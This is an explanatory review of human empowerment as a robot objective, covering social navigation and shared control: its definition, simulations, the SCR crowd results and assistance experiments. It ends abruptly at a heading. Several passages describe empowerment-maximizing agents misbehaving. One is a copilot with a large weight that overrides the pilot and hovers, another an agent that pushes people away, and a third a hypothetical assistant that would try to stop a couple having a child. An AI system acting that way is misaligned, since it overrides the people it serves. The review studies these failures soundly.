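# Human empowerment as a robot's objective in social navigation and shared control

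## What human empowerment measures, and the behaviour it predicts

Human empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's own actions can change what happens to them next. A small group of researchers has proposed it as an objective for robots that work among people. The robot chooses actions that keep the person's empowerment high, which leaves open whatever the person may want to do. This gives the robot the criterion of good behaviour it needs when it shares a corridor or a set of controls with someone, even though it seldom knows what that person wants and courtesy is hard to write down as a rule.

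The trouble with rules is clearest in social navigation, where a robot moving among people must respect their comfort and customs as well as avoid collisions. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort its aims into comfort (keeping out of personal space, not interfering with others' movement), naturalness (smooth motion that people can read) and sociability (etiquette). An engineer can easily reward a robot for arriving and penalize it for collisions, but etiquette is harder to specify because what counts as polite depends on the situation and the people in it. Van der Heiden and colleagues therefore trained their robot, SCR, partly on the empowerment of the people near it.

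In shared autonomy, a person and a program control one machine together, but the program isn't given the person's goal. A typical system, as *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes it, keeps a list of possible goals, infers which one the person has in mind, turns that goal into motions of a robot arm and blends those motions with the person's own commands. If the true goal is missing from the list, the robot assists toward the wrong one. Even with a complete list, the robot cannot identify the goal immediately, which *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) attributes to partial views, noisy sensors and the fact that many goals begin with the same actions. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds that people do not always act as the inference model assumes. A robot that maximizes human empowerment does not need to infer the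 goal, because someone who can bring about more outcomes will usually find it easier to bring about the one they want.

### The definition, with small numbers

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They likewise interpret the common preference for being healthy over sick, or free over imprisoned, as a preference for being prepared. Empowerment quantifies this preparedness as potential influence, so a person standing idle in an open square has plenty of it. It falls to zero when nothing the person could do would make a difference they can perceive.

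The formal definition treats the world as a communication channel. The person's action, A, goes in at one end, and the state in which they later find themselves, S′, comes out at the other. The empowerment of a starting state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The mutual information I is the number of bits that knowing the action gives about the later state. It equals H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the available actions lead to many different states, and the second is large when the same action can lead to different states. A person therefore scores high when they can reliably bring about any of many outcomes. For longer time horizons, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state at the end of it.

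The maximization over p(a), the probabilities of the different actions, is used only to score states, not to forecast actions. Du and colleagues stress that this distribution never generates behaviour, and Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of a cliff. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may give a clifftop a high score because jumping is one of the options there. It does not jump, because the state at the bottom has a low score. If its footing is unreliable, it also stays back from the edge.

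Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that when every action has one certain result, the capacity reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A person on a tiled floor who can step to any of four neighbouring tiles or stay put has five possible outcomes, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If a robot stands on one of those tiles, a step towards it leaves the person where they were, so four outcomes remain and the capacity drops to 2 bits. In a narrow corridor the person can only go forward, go back or stay, which gives 1.58 bits, and a robot in front of them reduces that to 1 bit. The robot removes 0.58 bits in the corridor but only 0.32 on open floor, so an objective of this kind keeps robots out of bottlenecks without a specific rule.

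Unpredictability also reduces empowerment. Suppose a person can choose only between left and right, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. If a robot jostles them so that one time in ten they end up on the side they did not choose, the capacity falls to 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, a loss of almost half. If this happens five times in ten, empowerment is zero because their choice no longer affects where they end up, even though they still reach each side as often as before.

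Empowerment does not account for what anyone wants. If a robot sent the person the wrong way every time, the score would still be a full bit, because each choice would still have its own certain result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can rank an interface with broad influence over irrelevant details above one that lets the person reach every goal they might have. Whether more empowerment means more help therefore depends on which outcomes the designer includes in the measure.

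### Three quantities in place of three laws

Salge and Polani argue for using empowerment in interactions between robots and people. They compare it with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself. They agree with the aims of the laws but object to expressing them in words. Lawyers still argue over what a word such as "harm" means, and a robot has no ready way to connect the word to anything it detects, because its sensors give it a quite different picture of the world from a person's. Empowerment is a channel capacity, so it can be defined without such words.

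Salge and Polani define three kinds of empowerment. The robot computes each one and chooses actions that raise it. *Robot empowerment* measures how much the robot's actions can influence its own later sensor readings. A robot that keeps it high avoids breakdowns and dead ends, so this measure stands in for self-preservation. *Human empowerment* measures how much the person's actions can influence what the person later perceives, and stands in for protecting people and keeping out of their way. *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* measures how much the person's actions can influence the robot's sensor readings. A robot that keeps it high stays where the person can affect it and responds to them consistently, which loosely resembles obedience. Salge and Polani treat the three as background motives beneath whatever job the robot has, not as a complete ethics.

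Robot empowerment is the oldest of these ideas, but on its own it makes a robot a poor companion. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed safety distance. Within that distance the robot can do nothing, so its empowerment is zero. Just outside it, the person can disable the robot by taking a step, and uncertainty about where they will step makes the robot's future harder to predict. The robot therefore has more empowerment farther away. A more accurate model of the person's movement sharpens the boundary of the low-empowerment area and would let the robot stay closer behind them as they walk, but the objective gives it no reason to approach people unless they can offer it something, such as repairs.

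An earlier simulation suggests that this avoidance is partly due to unpredictability. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes two discs moving on an empty plane. One steered to maximize its empowerment over the next four time steps. The other started out heading towards it, then either turned at random or went straight on. Only three of the plotted runs ended in a collision when the second disc turned at random, but most did when it went straight. The collisions were elastic, so a bump from a predictable disc threw the empowerment-maximizing disc in a direction it could calculate, and it lost little control. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that it would avoid all collisions if they broke its motors. On a pavement, a robot that behaved like this disc would rudely bump into people who walk steadily while avoiding those who walk erratically.

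Van der Heiden and colleagues go further and write that a self-empowered agent "will try to push others away". This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a person on the next tile reduces the robot's empowerment by 0.32 bits, and shoving the person aside would restore it. A robot on the next tile reduces a person's empowerment by the same amount. The disc simulation supports a weaker claim, that such an agent has no reason to avoid contact it can predict.

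### Maps of a person's empowerment

The robot's incentive changes when its objective is the person's empowerment. Salge and Polani calculated the person's empowerment in a flat simulated room for different robot positions and mapped the values. A robot with this objective would move towards the higher values. In their main example, a laser beam bars the person's way, but the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The values are highest when the robot is near the right-hand wall, where it cuts off the beam and the person can walk past the barrier. The robot has no instruction to shield anyone and no information that the person wants to cross. It would block the beam because doing so increases the number of positions the person can reach. This applies only when the person is already near the barrier. Someone on the far side of the room could not get past it within the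 time horizon, so the robot would have no reason to block the beam.

Human empowerment is low when the robot is immediately next to the person, because it would stand in their way. The same measure that leads the robot to help with the laser therefore also makes it polite, in the sense that it avoids obstructing people. This politeness is fairly limited, because the person's simulated sensors register only their own position. The robot could loom over someone without lowering the value, unless its closeness took away some of their moves or made the results of those moves uncertain. Salge and Polani acknowledge more generally that the choice of which human senses to model determines which of the person's abilities the robot will protect.

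A distant robot doesn't affect what the person can do, so it has no reason to come nearer or even stay in the building. Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment largely to address this problem. With the safety shutdown in place, transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot or leave it running by moving a little. In another version, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of the person. Transfer empowerment is then high throughout the area within sight, and the person could learn to steer the robot by gesture.

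The ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall, because the robot loses whatever control over its position the person gains. Salge and Polani therefore prefer the human-to-robot direction, since a robot that maximized its influence on the person's perceptions would have an incentive to take control away from the person.

### The game companion

A year before that proposal, *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, tried a similar mixture in a small dungeon game. A player, a computer-controlled companion and some enemies take turns to step, shoot or wait. The companion picks the action with the highest weighted sum of expected empowerments. The weights, found by experiment, are 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own, and 0.3 for transfer empowerment, here from the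 companion to the player. By default, the calculation covers sequences of two actions.

Much of the resulting behaviour looks like companionship. The companion shoots an enemy who is about to kill the player, even when that enemy poses no danger to the companion. It settles on squares diagonal to the player, close by but off the lines along which the player moves. It also follows the player through a narrow corridor. If it maximized only its own empowerment, it would stay out, because a corridor offers few moves.

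In most games, a character with one health point left can act as well as one in full health, so an injury doesn't reduce empowerment unless it kills. The companion therefore ignored attacks that would not be fatal within its short lookahead. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's calculations so that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines, and the companion then protected the player from injury as well as death.

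The other fix matters more for robots. The companion's model treated every action open to the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Squares in the player's line of fire therefore scored badly, and the companion tended to keep out of them, in effect avoiding the player it was meant to support. The fix, called "trust", excludes from the calculation any player action likely to cut the companion's empowerment to zero, which made the line of fire more acceptable. The designers added the assumption that the player won't take such actions by hand, since the empowerment formula doesn't supply it.

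They also staged a dilemma in which enemies threaten both characters at once. If the player can survive a hit, the companion first escapes its own death, letting the player be injured, and then returns to shoot the attacker. If the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues call their evidence qualitative. They built scenes to exhibit particular duties, watched what the companion did and adjusted the method as they went. No human players judged whether the companion was pleasant or useful.

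### Weights, horizons and the model of the person

The dilemma raises the question of how to weigh the quantities against each other. Asimov's laws are strictly ordered, but Salge and Polani reject a strict order here. Some action can nearly always raise human empowerment slightly, so a robot that put it first would almost never act on the other two. A weighted sum avoids this problem, but the weights are arbitrary. They conjecture that, over a long enough horizon, maximising human empowerment alone might also protect the other two quantities, because a robot that is broken or out of reach cannot help anyone later. They imagine a choice between scratching one person and letting every robot on earth perish. The scratch would reduce human empowerment now, but losing all the robots would reduce it far more over the following years. They do not simulate this, and long horizons are difficult to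 handle with this method.

The horizon is the main free parameter, and computation grows steeply with it. Salge and Polani expect a robot with a short horizon to handle dangers such as a bullet or a pit, but to misjudge anything that restricts people now for their later benefit, such as environmental laws. They think the method is best suited to preventing obstruction and interference that have immediate consequences, which describes social navigation fairly well. Some estimates of empowerment require less computation. To train with real users, Du and colleagues used one of these, the variance of the end states in random simulated rollouts.

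Another limit of the 2017 calculations is that they fix each sequence of actions in advance and consider only where it ends. The imagined person therefore never responds to what the robot does along the way, although people in a crowd do so constantly. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani have since worked on a form of empowerment that accounts for feedback, in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use one in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

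The one physical robot that Salge and Polani show used its own empowerment, so it does not test human empowerment. Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built this wheeled robot to follow a human co-worker around obstacles. It carried a map of its empowerment, computed in advance for each part of the room, which steered it away from corners and tight gaps. The engineers scaled up the values near the person to make the robot follow. They kept it at a polite distance with an ordinary rule that set every value within one metre of the person to zero.

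The evidence so far on the person's empowerment consists of maps and staged scenes. In each, the researchers specified the person's possible actions and their outcomes, and the computer worked out where a robot should stand. These cases show that when the robot's model of the person is right, the objective favours clearing the way, keeping off the person's path, and indifference at a distance. The example of the player's arrows shows how quickly that behaviour can change when the model is wrong.

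## Simulated crowds: a robot rewarded for pedestrians' freedom to move

The Socially Compliant Robot (SCR) extended human empowerment from maps and staged scenes to a moving crowd, where pedestrians have their own destinations. Van der Heiden and colleagues credit Salge and Polani with the idea and add a way to train a robot on it. Salge had no part in SCR, but he later worked with van der Heiden on a reward called "social empowerment". *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses this reward to keep artificial agents responsive to one another. An earlier draft of the SCR paper, *Social navigation with human empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (van der Heiden, Weiß and colleagues, 2020), describes the method and most of the simulation results.

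### Estimating a pedestrian's empowerment

The method centres a grid on each pedestrian, with cells 0.1 metres wide. Each cell records whether a neighbour is there and, if so, the neighbour's velocity. This grid, z, is the pedestrian's state. The action, a, is the velocity the pedestrian might choose next, and the outcome, z′, is the grid one time step later. A pedestrian has high empowerment when different velocities would reliably lead to different grids. The grid contains no destination, so the robot does not estimate where anyone is heading.

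With continuous velocities, the robot cannot simply count outcomes as one can on a tiled floor. Three neural networks produce an estimate instead. The *source* network, w, gives the probability of each velocity the pedestrian might try. The *transition* network predicts the grid that would follow. The *planning* network, q, works backwards from the grids before and after to the velocity that probably connected them. The estimate is an average over many sampled velocities:

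E[ln q(a | z′, z) − ln w(a | z)]

The difference measures how much easier it is to identify the action once the outcome is known. Suppose a person goes left or right with equal probability. If the outcome always reveals the choice, q is 1 and the estimate is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If a robot jostles the person onto the wrong side one time in ten, a well-trained planning network assigns 90% probability to the person having chosen the side where they ended up, and the estimate is 0.53 bits, which is the exact capacity. A poorly trained network that assigned only 70% would give 0.36 bits. Errors in q can only lower the average, so the estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, and training raises it towards the true value.

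That guarantee depends on an accurate transition network. In the draft's version of the algorithm, training adjusts all three networks, including the transition network, to raise the estimate. This favours predictions that exaggerate people's control rather than correct ones. Training the transition network only to reduce its prediction errors would be safer.

### A partly hand-written reward

At each step SCR receives

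(1 − b) × empowerment + b × task reward, with b = 0.25

Empowerment therefore has three times the weight of the task reward (four times in the draft, which omits the factor 1 − b). But the two terms have different scales, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean more influence on the robot's behaviour. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. It also includes a penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of anyone, which rises from zero at that distance to about 0.1 at contact.

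The robot's reward is partly hard-coded, although Van der Heiden and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it "does not require a (hard-coded) reward function". Engineers chose the 0.2 metres and the size of the penalty, and a robot with this reward would have a reason to keep some distance from people even if its empowerment term were zero.

SCR's main rival, SARL (Socially Attentive Reinforcement Learning), has the same task reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* to identify which people in a crowd matter most to the robot's path. Its network computes features for each person from that person's movement and the robot's, and the full version adds a coarse map of the people nearby. The network then weights each person by an attention score. In one crowded scene, SARL gave the highest score to the person likely to come closest within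 the next few steps, ahead of someone who was closer at that moment. Its reward penalizes hitting pedestrians or coming too close to them, but not delaying them.

Both robots first learn from demonstrations by ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule under which each agent adjusts its velocity, assuming the others will do their share of the avoiding. For SARL, Chen and colleagues recorded 3,000 demonstration episodes. Each robot then learns by trial and error for 10,000 more episodes, choosing actions at random half the time at first and a tenth of the time from the midpoint on. SCR's empowerment estimate covers only one step ahead, but its value network learns to predict the sum of future rewards, so the robot can learn to stop now to give people more room later.

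### What the pedestrians gained

In each of 500 test episodes, the robot moves among five simulated pedestrians, who also follow ORCA. SCR uses the simulator that Chen and colleagues built for SARL. People start around a circle with a four-metre radius and walk to the opposite side, so everyone meets in the middle. As a baseline, the experimenters also made a SARL robot invisible to the pedestrians. The pedestrians do not step aside for this robot, so their travel time shows how long the walk takes when no robot disturbs them.

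| Robot | People's travel time (s) | Robot's travel time (s) | Robot's path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 9.1 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| SARL | 10.7 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| SARL, invisible to people | 9.1 | 11.5 | 10.7 |

SARL delayed each pedestrian by 1.6 seconds on average, about 18% of the undisturbed time. SCR caused no measurable delay, saving the five pedestrians a total of eight seconds of walking time compared with SARL, and arrived only 0.3 seconds later. The path lengths suggest that SARL crossed quickly because people moved out of its way when they could see it. When they couldn't, it had to make a detour of a metre and a half.

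SCR also moved more smoothly than SARL, with lower jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This fits the theory, since a robot that lurches makes the results of a pedestrian's steps harder to predict. On average, SCR came as close to people as SARL did, and both spent 3% of the time within the 0.2-metre penalty zone. SCR's politeness therefore appears to lie almost entirely in yielding and moving smoothly.

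One scene from the draft illustrates the yielding. SARL heads straight for its goal, overtaking two people and making a third change course. It arrives after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five pedestrians have reached their destinations. In the same scene, SCR waits at six seconds and lets those three people pass. It arrives after 10.5 seconds, when all five pedestrians have reached their destinations. This comparison slightly favors SCR, because its pedestrians are counted 1.3 seconds later, and some of the remaining three in SARL's run may have arrived in that time.

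The tables include no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.3 seconds would persist if the models were retrained. The collision rates were 0.2% for SCR and 0.1% for SARL, or 1 and 0.5 collisions in 500 episodes. The 1.6-second effect is much larger, and I expect it to persist.

Its cause is less certain, because SCR and SARL differ in their networks and inputs as well as in their rewards. SCR also receives its empowerment reward at every step, but the bonus for arriving only once, when the episode ends. If the empowerment estimates are positive, a robot can collect more reward by taking longer, whether or not its waiting helps anyone. Two further runs of SCR would have separated these explanations, one without the empowerment term and one with a constant bonus in its place.

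The comparison does not appear to disadvantage SARL. Its scores with a visible robot are close to those Chen and colleagues published. With an invisible robot, it took 11.5 seconds here and about 10.5 in the original tests, where Chen and colleagues had removed the closeness penalty. A more serious limit is that the pedestrians all follow the same avoidance rule. They never hesitate, stop to talk or take offence, and SCR was trained among the same kind of pedestrians it was tested with. The published paper adds an interactive user study, but the travel times and jerk come only from simulation.

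### Empowerment as a score for other robots

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used human empowerment to score navigation policies instead of training them. They argue that the usual measures, such as intrusions into personal space, miss how much control people keep over their own movement. They compared four policies in a modified version of the same simulator:

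- ORCA, with no extra safety margin
- Linear, which drives straight to the goal at constant velocity
- SARL
- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning method

Each policy ran 500 times among ORCA-controlled pedestrians crossing a circle. Baddam and colleagues estimated every pedestrian's empowerment at each step with the same three kinds of network, then averaged the estimates over each pedestrian's walk and over all pedestrians in the scene.

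As one would hope, the empowerment score fell as people converged on the centre, recovered as they dispersed, and was lower in larger crowds. In one ORCA episode, the standard discomfort measure stayed at zero until the agents were very close and then spiked, whereas empowerment had already been falling gradually. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank, gave a statistic of 1,233.4 and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶⁵. With 2,000 trials, this implies that differences between policies account for about 62% of the variance in ranks. In follow-up comparisons, SAC and Linear each differed significantly from every other policy, but ORCA and SARL did not differ significantly from each other.

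Baddam and colleagues show how the four policies rank by empowerment only in a plot of the distributions, without a table of averages. By success rate, SAC ranks first at 99%, followed by ORCA at 46%, SARL at 44% and Linear at 5%. They explain that a policy with a low success rate can still have a high empowerment score because a collision ends the episode, and the average then covers only the steps before it. This is awkward for a measure of social compliance, since an early collision can exclude the part of the crossing where the robot's score would have dropped.

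There is also some doubt about whether the networks measure empowerment as defined. Baddam and colleagues train the source network to imitate the pedestrians' observed actions, not to search for the actions with the most influence. The result is closer to *effective empowerment*, the information between the actions people take under a given policy and their later state. The grid raises a second problem, because a pedestrian with nobody nearby has a grid that stays empty whichever way they step. By the definition, their empowerment should then be zero, yet the reported scores are highest when people are far apart. The score may still be a useful index of crowding, but it does not seem to be quite the quantity in the formula.

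Nobody rated the robots' behaviour in this study, and Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to find out whether the score matches people's perceptions. The statistical tests cannot answer that, because a measure can distinguish between robots without measuring courtesy. Path length or average speed, for example, would probably separate a robot that drives in a straight line from one that weaves through a crowd. To show that empowerment reflects what bothers people, researchers would have to collect scores and ratings for the same encounters and check whether they are correlated.

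Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, ran that kind of check on eleven standard measures, though not on empowerment. They recorded 24 encounters between a real robot and people walking in a laboratory, then had 70 survey participants watch overhead animations of the encounters and rate how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and foresighted the robot was. The measures captured some of these qualities, but Trepella and colleagues concluded that the measures still represented important subjective factors poorly.

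Raters do not always agree, either. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 49 people to train a measure of social navigation. They kept 22 raters after excluding people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed too much from the group. They also told raters what the robot was doing, because passing people at speed is more acceptable when a robot carries urgent medical equipment than when it is going back to recharge, a difference that an empowerment score would not reflect.

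### Who gives way

Average empowerment also doesn't show who yielded. A pedestrian who swerves early around a robot that doesn't react may keep many options for the rest of the walk, which raises the robot's score. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, found the same gap in commonly used measures, none of which specifically captures whether two agents approaching head-on both cooperate or one forces the other aside.

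Their remedy, extended by Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) in *Responsibility and Engagement*, starts by predicting how close two agents would come if both kept their current velocities. The conflict is greatest when they are heading straight for each other, and it counts for more as the encounter approaches. *Responsibility* is the share of the conflict that an agent removes by changing its own movement, and *Engagement* is the share it adds. If only the pedestrian steps aside, the pedestrian has 100% of the Responsibility, and if both move equally, each has 50%.

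Probst and colleagues tested the measures in a simulated space ten metres square with 20 pedestrians. When the robot ignored everyone, the median Responsibility of the people it met was about 99%. A short-sighted robot that reacted only within one metre had a median Responsibility of 3%, and one that used the same avoidance model as the pedestrians had a median of 33%. SCR's pause in the five-person scene is the sort of action that would increase its Responsibility. Travel times are consistent with this, but they cannot show which encounter caused a delay or who resolved it.

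A low share is not always rude. When a robot overtakes someone from behind, that person cannot be expected to make room for it, so zero Responsibility is acceptable. Probst and colleagues therefore do not judge behaviour by these numbers. They plan to compare them with recordings of human pedestrians, and suggest user studies to learn how much yielding people expect from a robot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) lists politeness separately from safety and comfort among its eight principles. Under this scheme, SCR's collision rate measures safety, while its jerk and separation mainly measure comfort. The best evidence of politeness is the time SCR saved pedestrians by letting them pass.

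That is *physical* politeness, which includes not cutting people off. Francis and colleagues also describe *communicative* politeness, such as saying "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces the robot into someone's personal space. SCR cannot do this because its only action is to choose a velocity, and an apology would not appear in a pedestrian's grid. Francis and colleagues add that judging politeness often requires human evaluation. Most research on social navigation still takes place in simulations and laboratories, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of encounters with robots in public spaces.

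## Simulated assistance: helping a person whose goal is unknown

Unlike the pedestrians around SCR, who needed only room to walk, a person with a heavy box in their way needs the robot to move something. If the robot doesn't know where the person is going, it may move the wrong thing. Du and colleagues tested whether human empowerment can guide this kind of help.

In one thought experiment, a robot operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal, it may misread their movements and open door B instead. If it maximizes their empowerment, it opens both B and C, because each leads somewhere new. It keeps A and D closed because opening them wouldn't raise the person's empowerment. The person is too big to fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

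The assistant's reward is

R_original + c × human empowerment

R_original covers what the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term. That term depends on what the person's own actions can achieve, so clearing a blocked hallway scores higher than carrying the person down it.

The empowerment proxy, the variance of end states in random simulated rollouts, takes less computation than empowerment itself but is less accurate. It rises when end states are far apart, whether because of the person's choices or because of chance. The proxy stands in for the term H(S′ | s) in the definition of empowerment and leaves out H(S′ | A, s). Du and colleagues therefore must assume that noise is small and uniform across states. On a patch of ice, for example, a person would slide at random and could end up in widely scattered states,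 so the proxy would be high even though the person has little control there.

Variance also depends more on how far apart the reachable places are than on how many there are. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor, and is equally likely to end up at either, has a variance of 25 square metres. The variance falls to about 8 square metres if the person is equally likely to stop anywhere along the corridor, even though there are far more places to stop.

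### Moving blocks

In the first simulation, a person heads straight for a goal on a grid, but blocks too heavy for them to move stand in the way. The assistant can slide any block into a free neighbouring cell. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. One version infers the goal by updating a probability for each candidate after every step the person takes. The other samples 1,000 possible futures and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements they produce.

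Du and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition. Either two blocks trapped the person in a corner, or four blocks surrounded them at the centre. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person at the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
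| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Empowerment proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

Inference works better than empowerment when it has a short, correct list of goals. It always succeeds, and at the centre it gets the person to the goal in little more than half as many steps. Its average is even lower, at 2.27 steps, when every cell is a candidate, but that average excludes the half of the trials that failed.

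The failures occur when an assistant that is wrong or unsure about the goal puts a block on it. The person walks to the next cell and stops. Since the assistant learns only from the person's movements, it gets no more evidence, and both wait until the trial times out after 1,000 steps. Standing beside one particular block for hundreds of steps is a strong hint about the goal, so a better inference model might have broken the deadlock. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment at this point. It would move the block because the block keeps the person from entering a cell.

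### A copilot that cannot see the landing site

In Lunar Lander, the second simulation, a pilot steers a spacecraft with a main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags. A copilot receives data on the craft's motion and the pilot's last 20 commands, but not on the flags. It overrides a command only when it estimates that the best available one is better by more than a set margin.

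The copilot could not see the goal, but its reward also depended on landing there. This reward encourages any copilot trained with it to infer the destination from the pilot's commands. The empowerment proxy was added as a bonus with a weight of c = 0.001. The experiment therefore tests whether empowerment improves an assistant that already has a task reward, and cannot show how an assistant would behave with empowerment as its only objective.

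The pilots were deliberately impaired versions of a trained program that landed successfully 58.2% of the time. Adding the bonus had these effects on their landing rates:

- The noisy pilot, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, improved from 8.5% to 30.7%.
- The sensor pilot, which moved left or right towards the goal but never used the main thruster, improved from 2.8% to 10.8%.
- The laggy pilot, which repeated its previous action 85% of the time, went from 38.4% to 37.3%.
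- A pilot that did nothing at all went from 5.9% to 9.7%.

With the ordinary copilot, the noisy pilot landed less often than the 11.6% it achieved alone. The idle pilot gives no commands for the copilot to support, so its improvement must come from the copilot flying more steadily. Some of the other pilots' improvement may have the same source. Du and colleagues also tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and reported the best, which gave the bonus version a round of tuning that the ordinary copilot did not need.

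When the empowerment weight c is too large, the copilot overrides the pilot and hovers. A craft in the air can reach many positions but one on the ground can reach almost none, so landing reduces empowerment even when the pilot wants to land. Du and colleagues kept the small weight for a later test with 20 people.

Achieving other goals can also leave a person with fewer options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant whose only objective was to maximize their options would try to prevent them from having the child.

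### From two blocks to a kitchen

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger worlds, where simulating enough random futures becomes impractical. Their assistant learns two predictors of the person's later state, s⁺. One takes into account the person's current action, a_H, and the other does not. Both know the assistant's own action, a_R. The assistant's reward is

log P(s⁺ | s, a_H, a_R) − log P(s⁺ | s, a_R)

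If knowing that the person stepped left makes the state that follows four times as probable, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average reward is the person's effective empowerment, which is based on the actions they actually take. The predictors learn to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn from other moments, so they don't need a simulator.

With two blocks on Du and colleagues' grid, the new method took longer to learn than theirs but eventually did as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in the cooking game Overcooked, where a program trained by imitation played the human cook. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the cook's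 reward, and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. Across three kitchens, the new assistant scored between 21% and 40% more than the random one. The assistant that inferred the cook's reward never beat the random one by more than a point, so outscoring it is weak evidence against goal inference in general.

They also prove that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains, so more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for that average. The proof assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible preferences are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because people care about very few of the differences between states of a room.

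Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it and prove that a person's power to reach their possible goals sets a minimum for their empowerment. But high empowerment does not guarantee that the person can reach those goals. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals. Over three steps, a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals scores 9 bits of empowerment, while an interface that lets the person reach any of them scores 3.70 bits.

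### Goal inference without a fixed list

Du and colleagues argued against goal inference largely because a list of possible goals can be too long or omit the right one, but recent work has weakened that argument. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) scaled goal-based assistance to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a building game similar to Minecraft. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to infer what someone steering a robot wants it to do. *Casper* still chooses from a library of skills, but it can recognize new objects.

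The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* has no fixed list of goals. A language model keeps proposing goals that fit the scene, such as putting food in an oven the person has just opened, and the person's joystick movements raise or lower the probability of each. The robot helps only when the probability of one goal exceeds 80%, and it then supplies just a tenth of the combined motion. If the person's movements fit none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to them. Returning control would prevent the deadlock on the grid only if the person could move the block themselves.

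*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with VIM, a model that describes the person's goal in a free-form sentence based on a few frames of video. Someone who picks up an apple might mean to put it on a plate or hand it to another person, so VIM predicts both the current action and its purpose. VIM's predicted purposes scored 0.82 for similarity to the correct description, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Luna. This suggests that general-purpose models need special training for the task. VIM scored 0.72 when neither the action nor the purpose had appeared in its training data. The operator must approve the predicted purpose before the robot takes over.

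These systems can still guess the person's goal wrong, and they limit the damage by asking the person or backing off. Neither of the two 2026 studies compared its system with an assistant that maximizes empowerment. The direct comparisons between goal inference and empowerment come from small simulated worlds, where the goal-inference assistant can neither ask nor back off.

### What happens to a bystander

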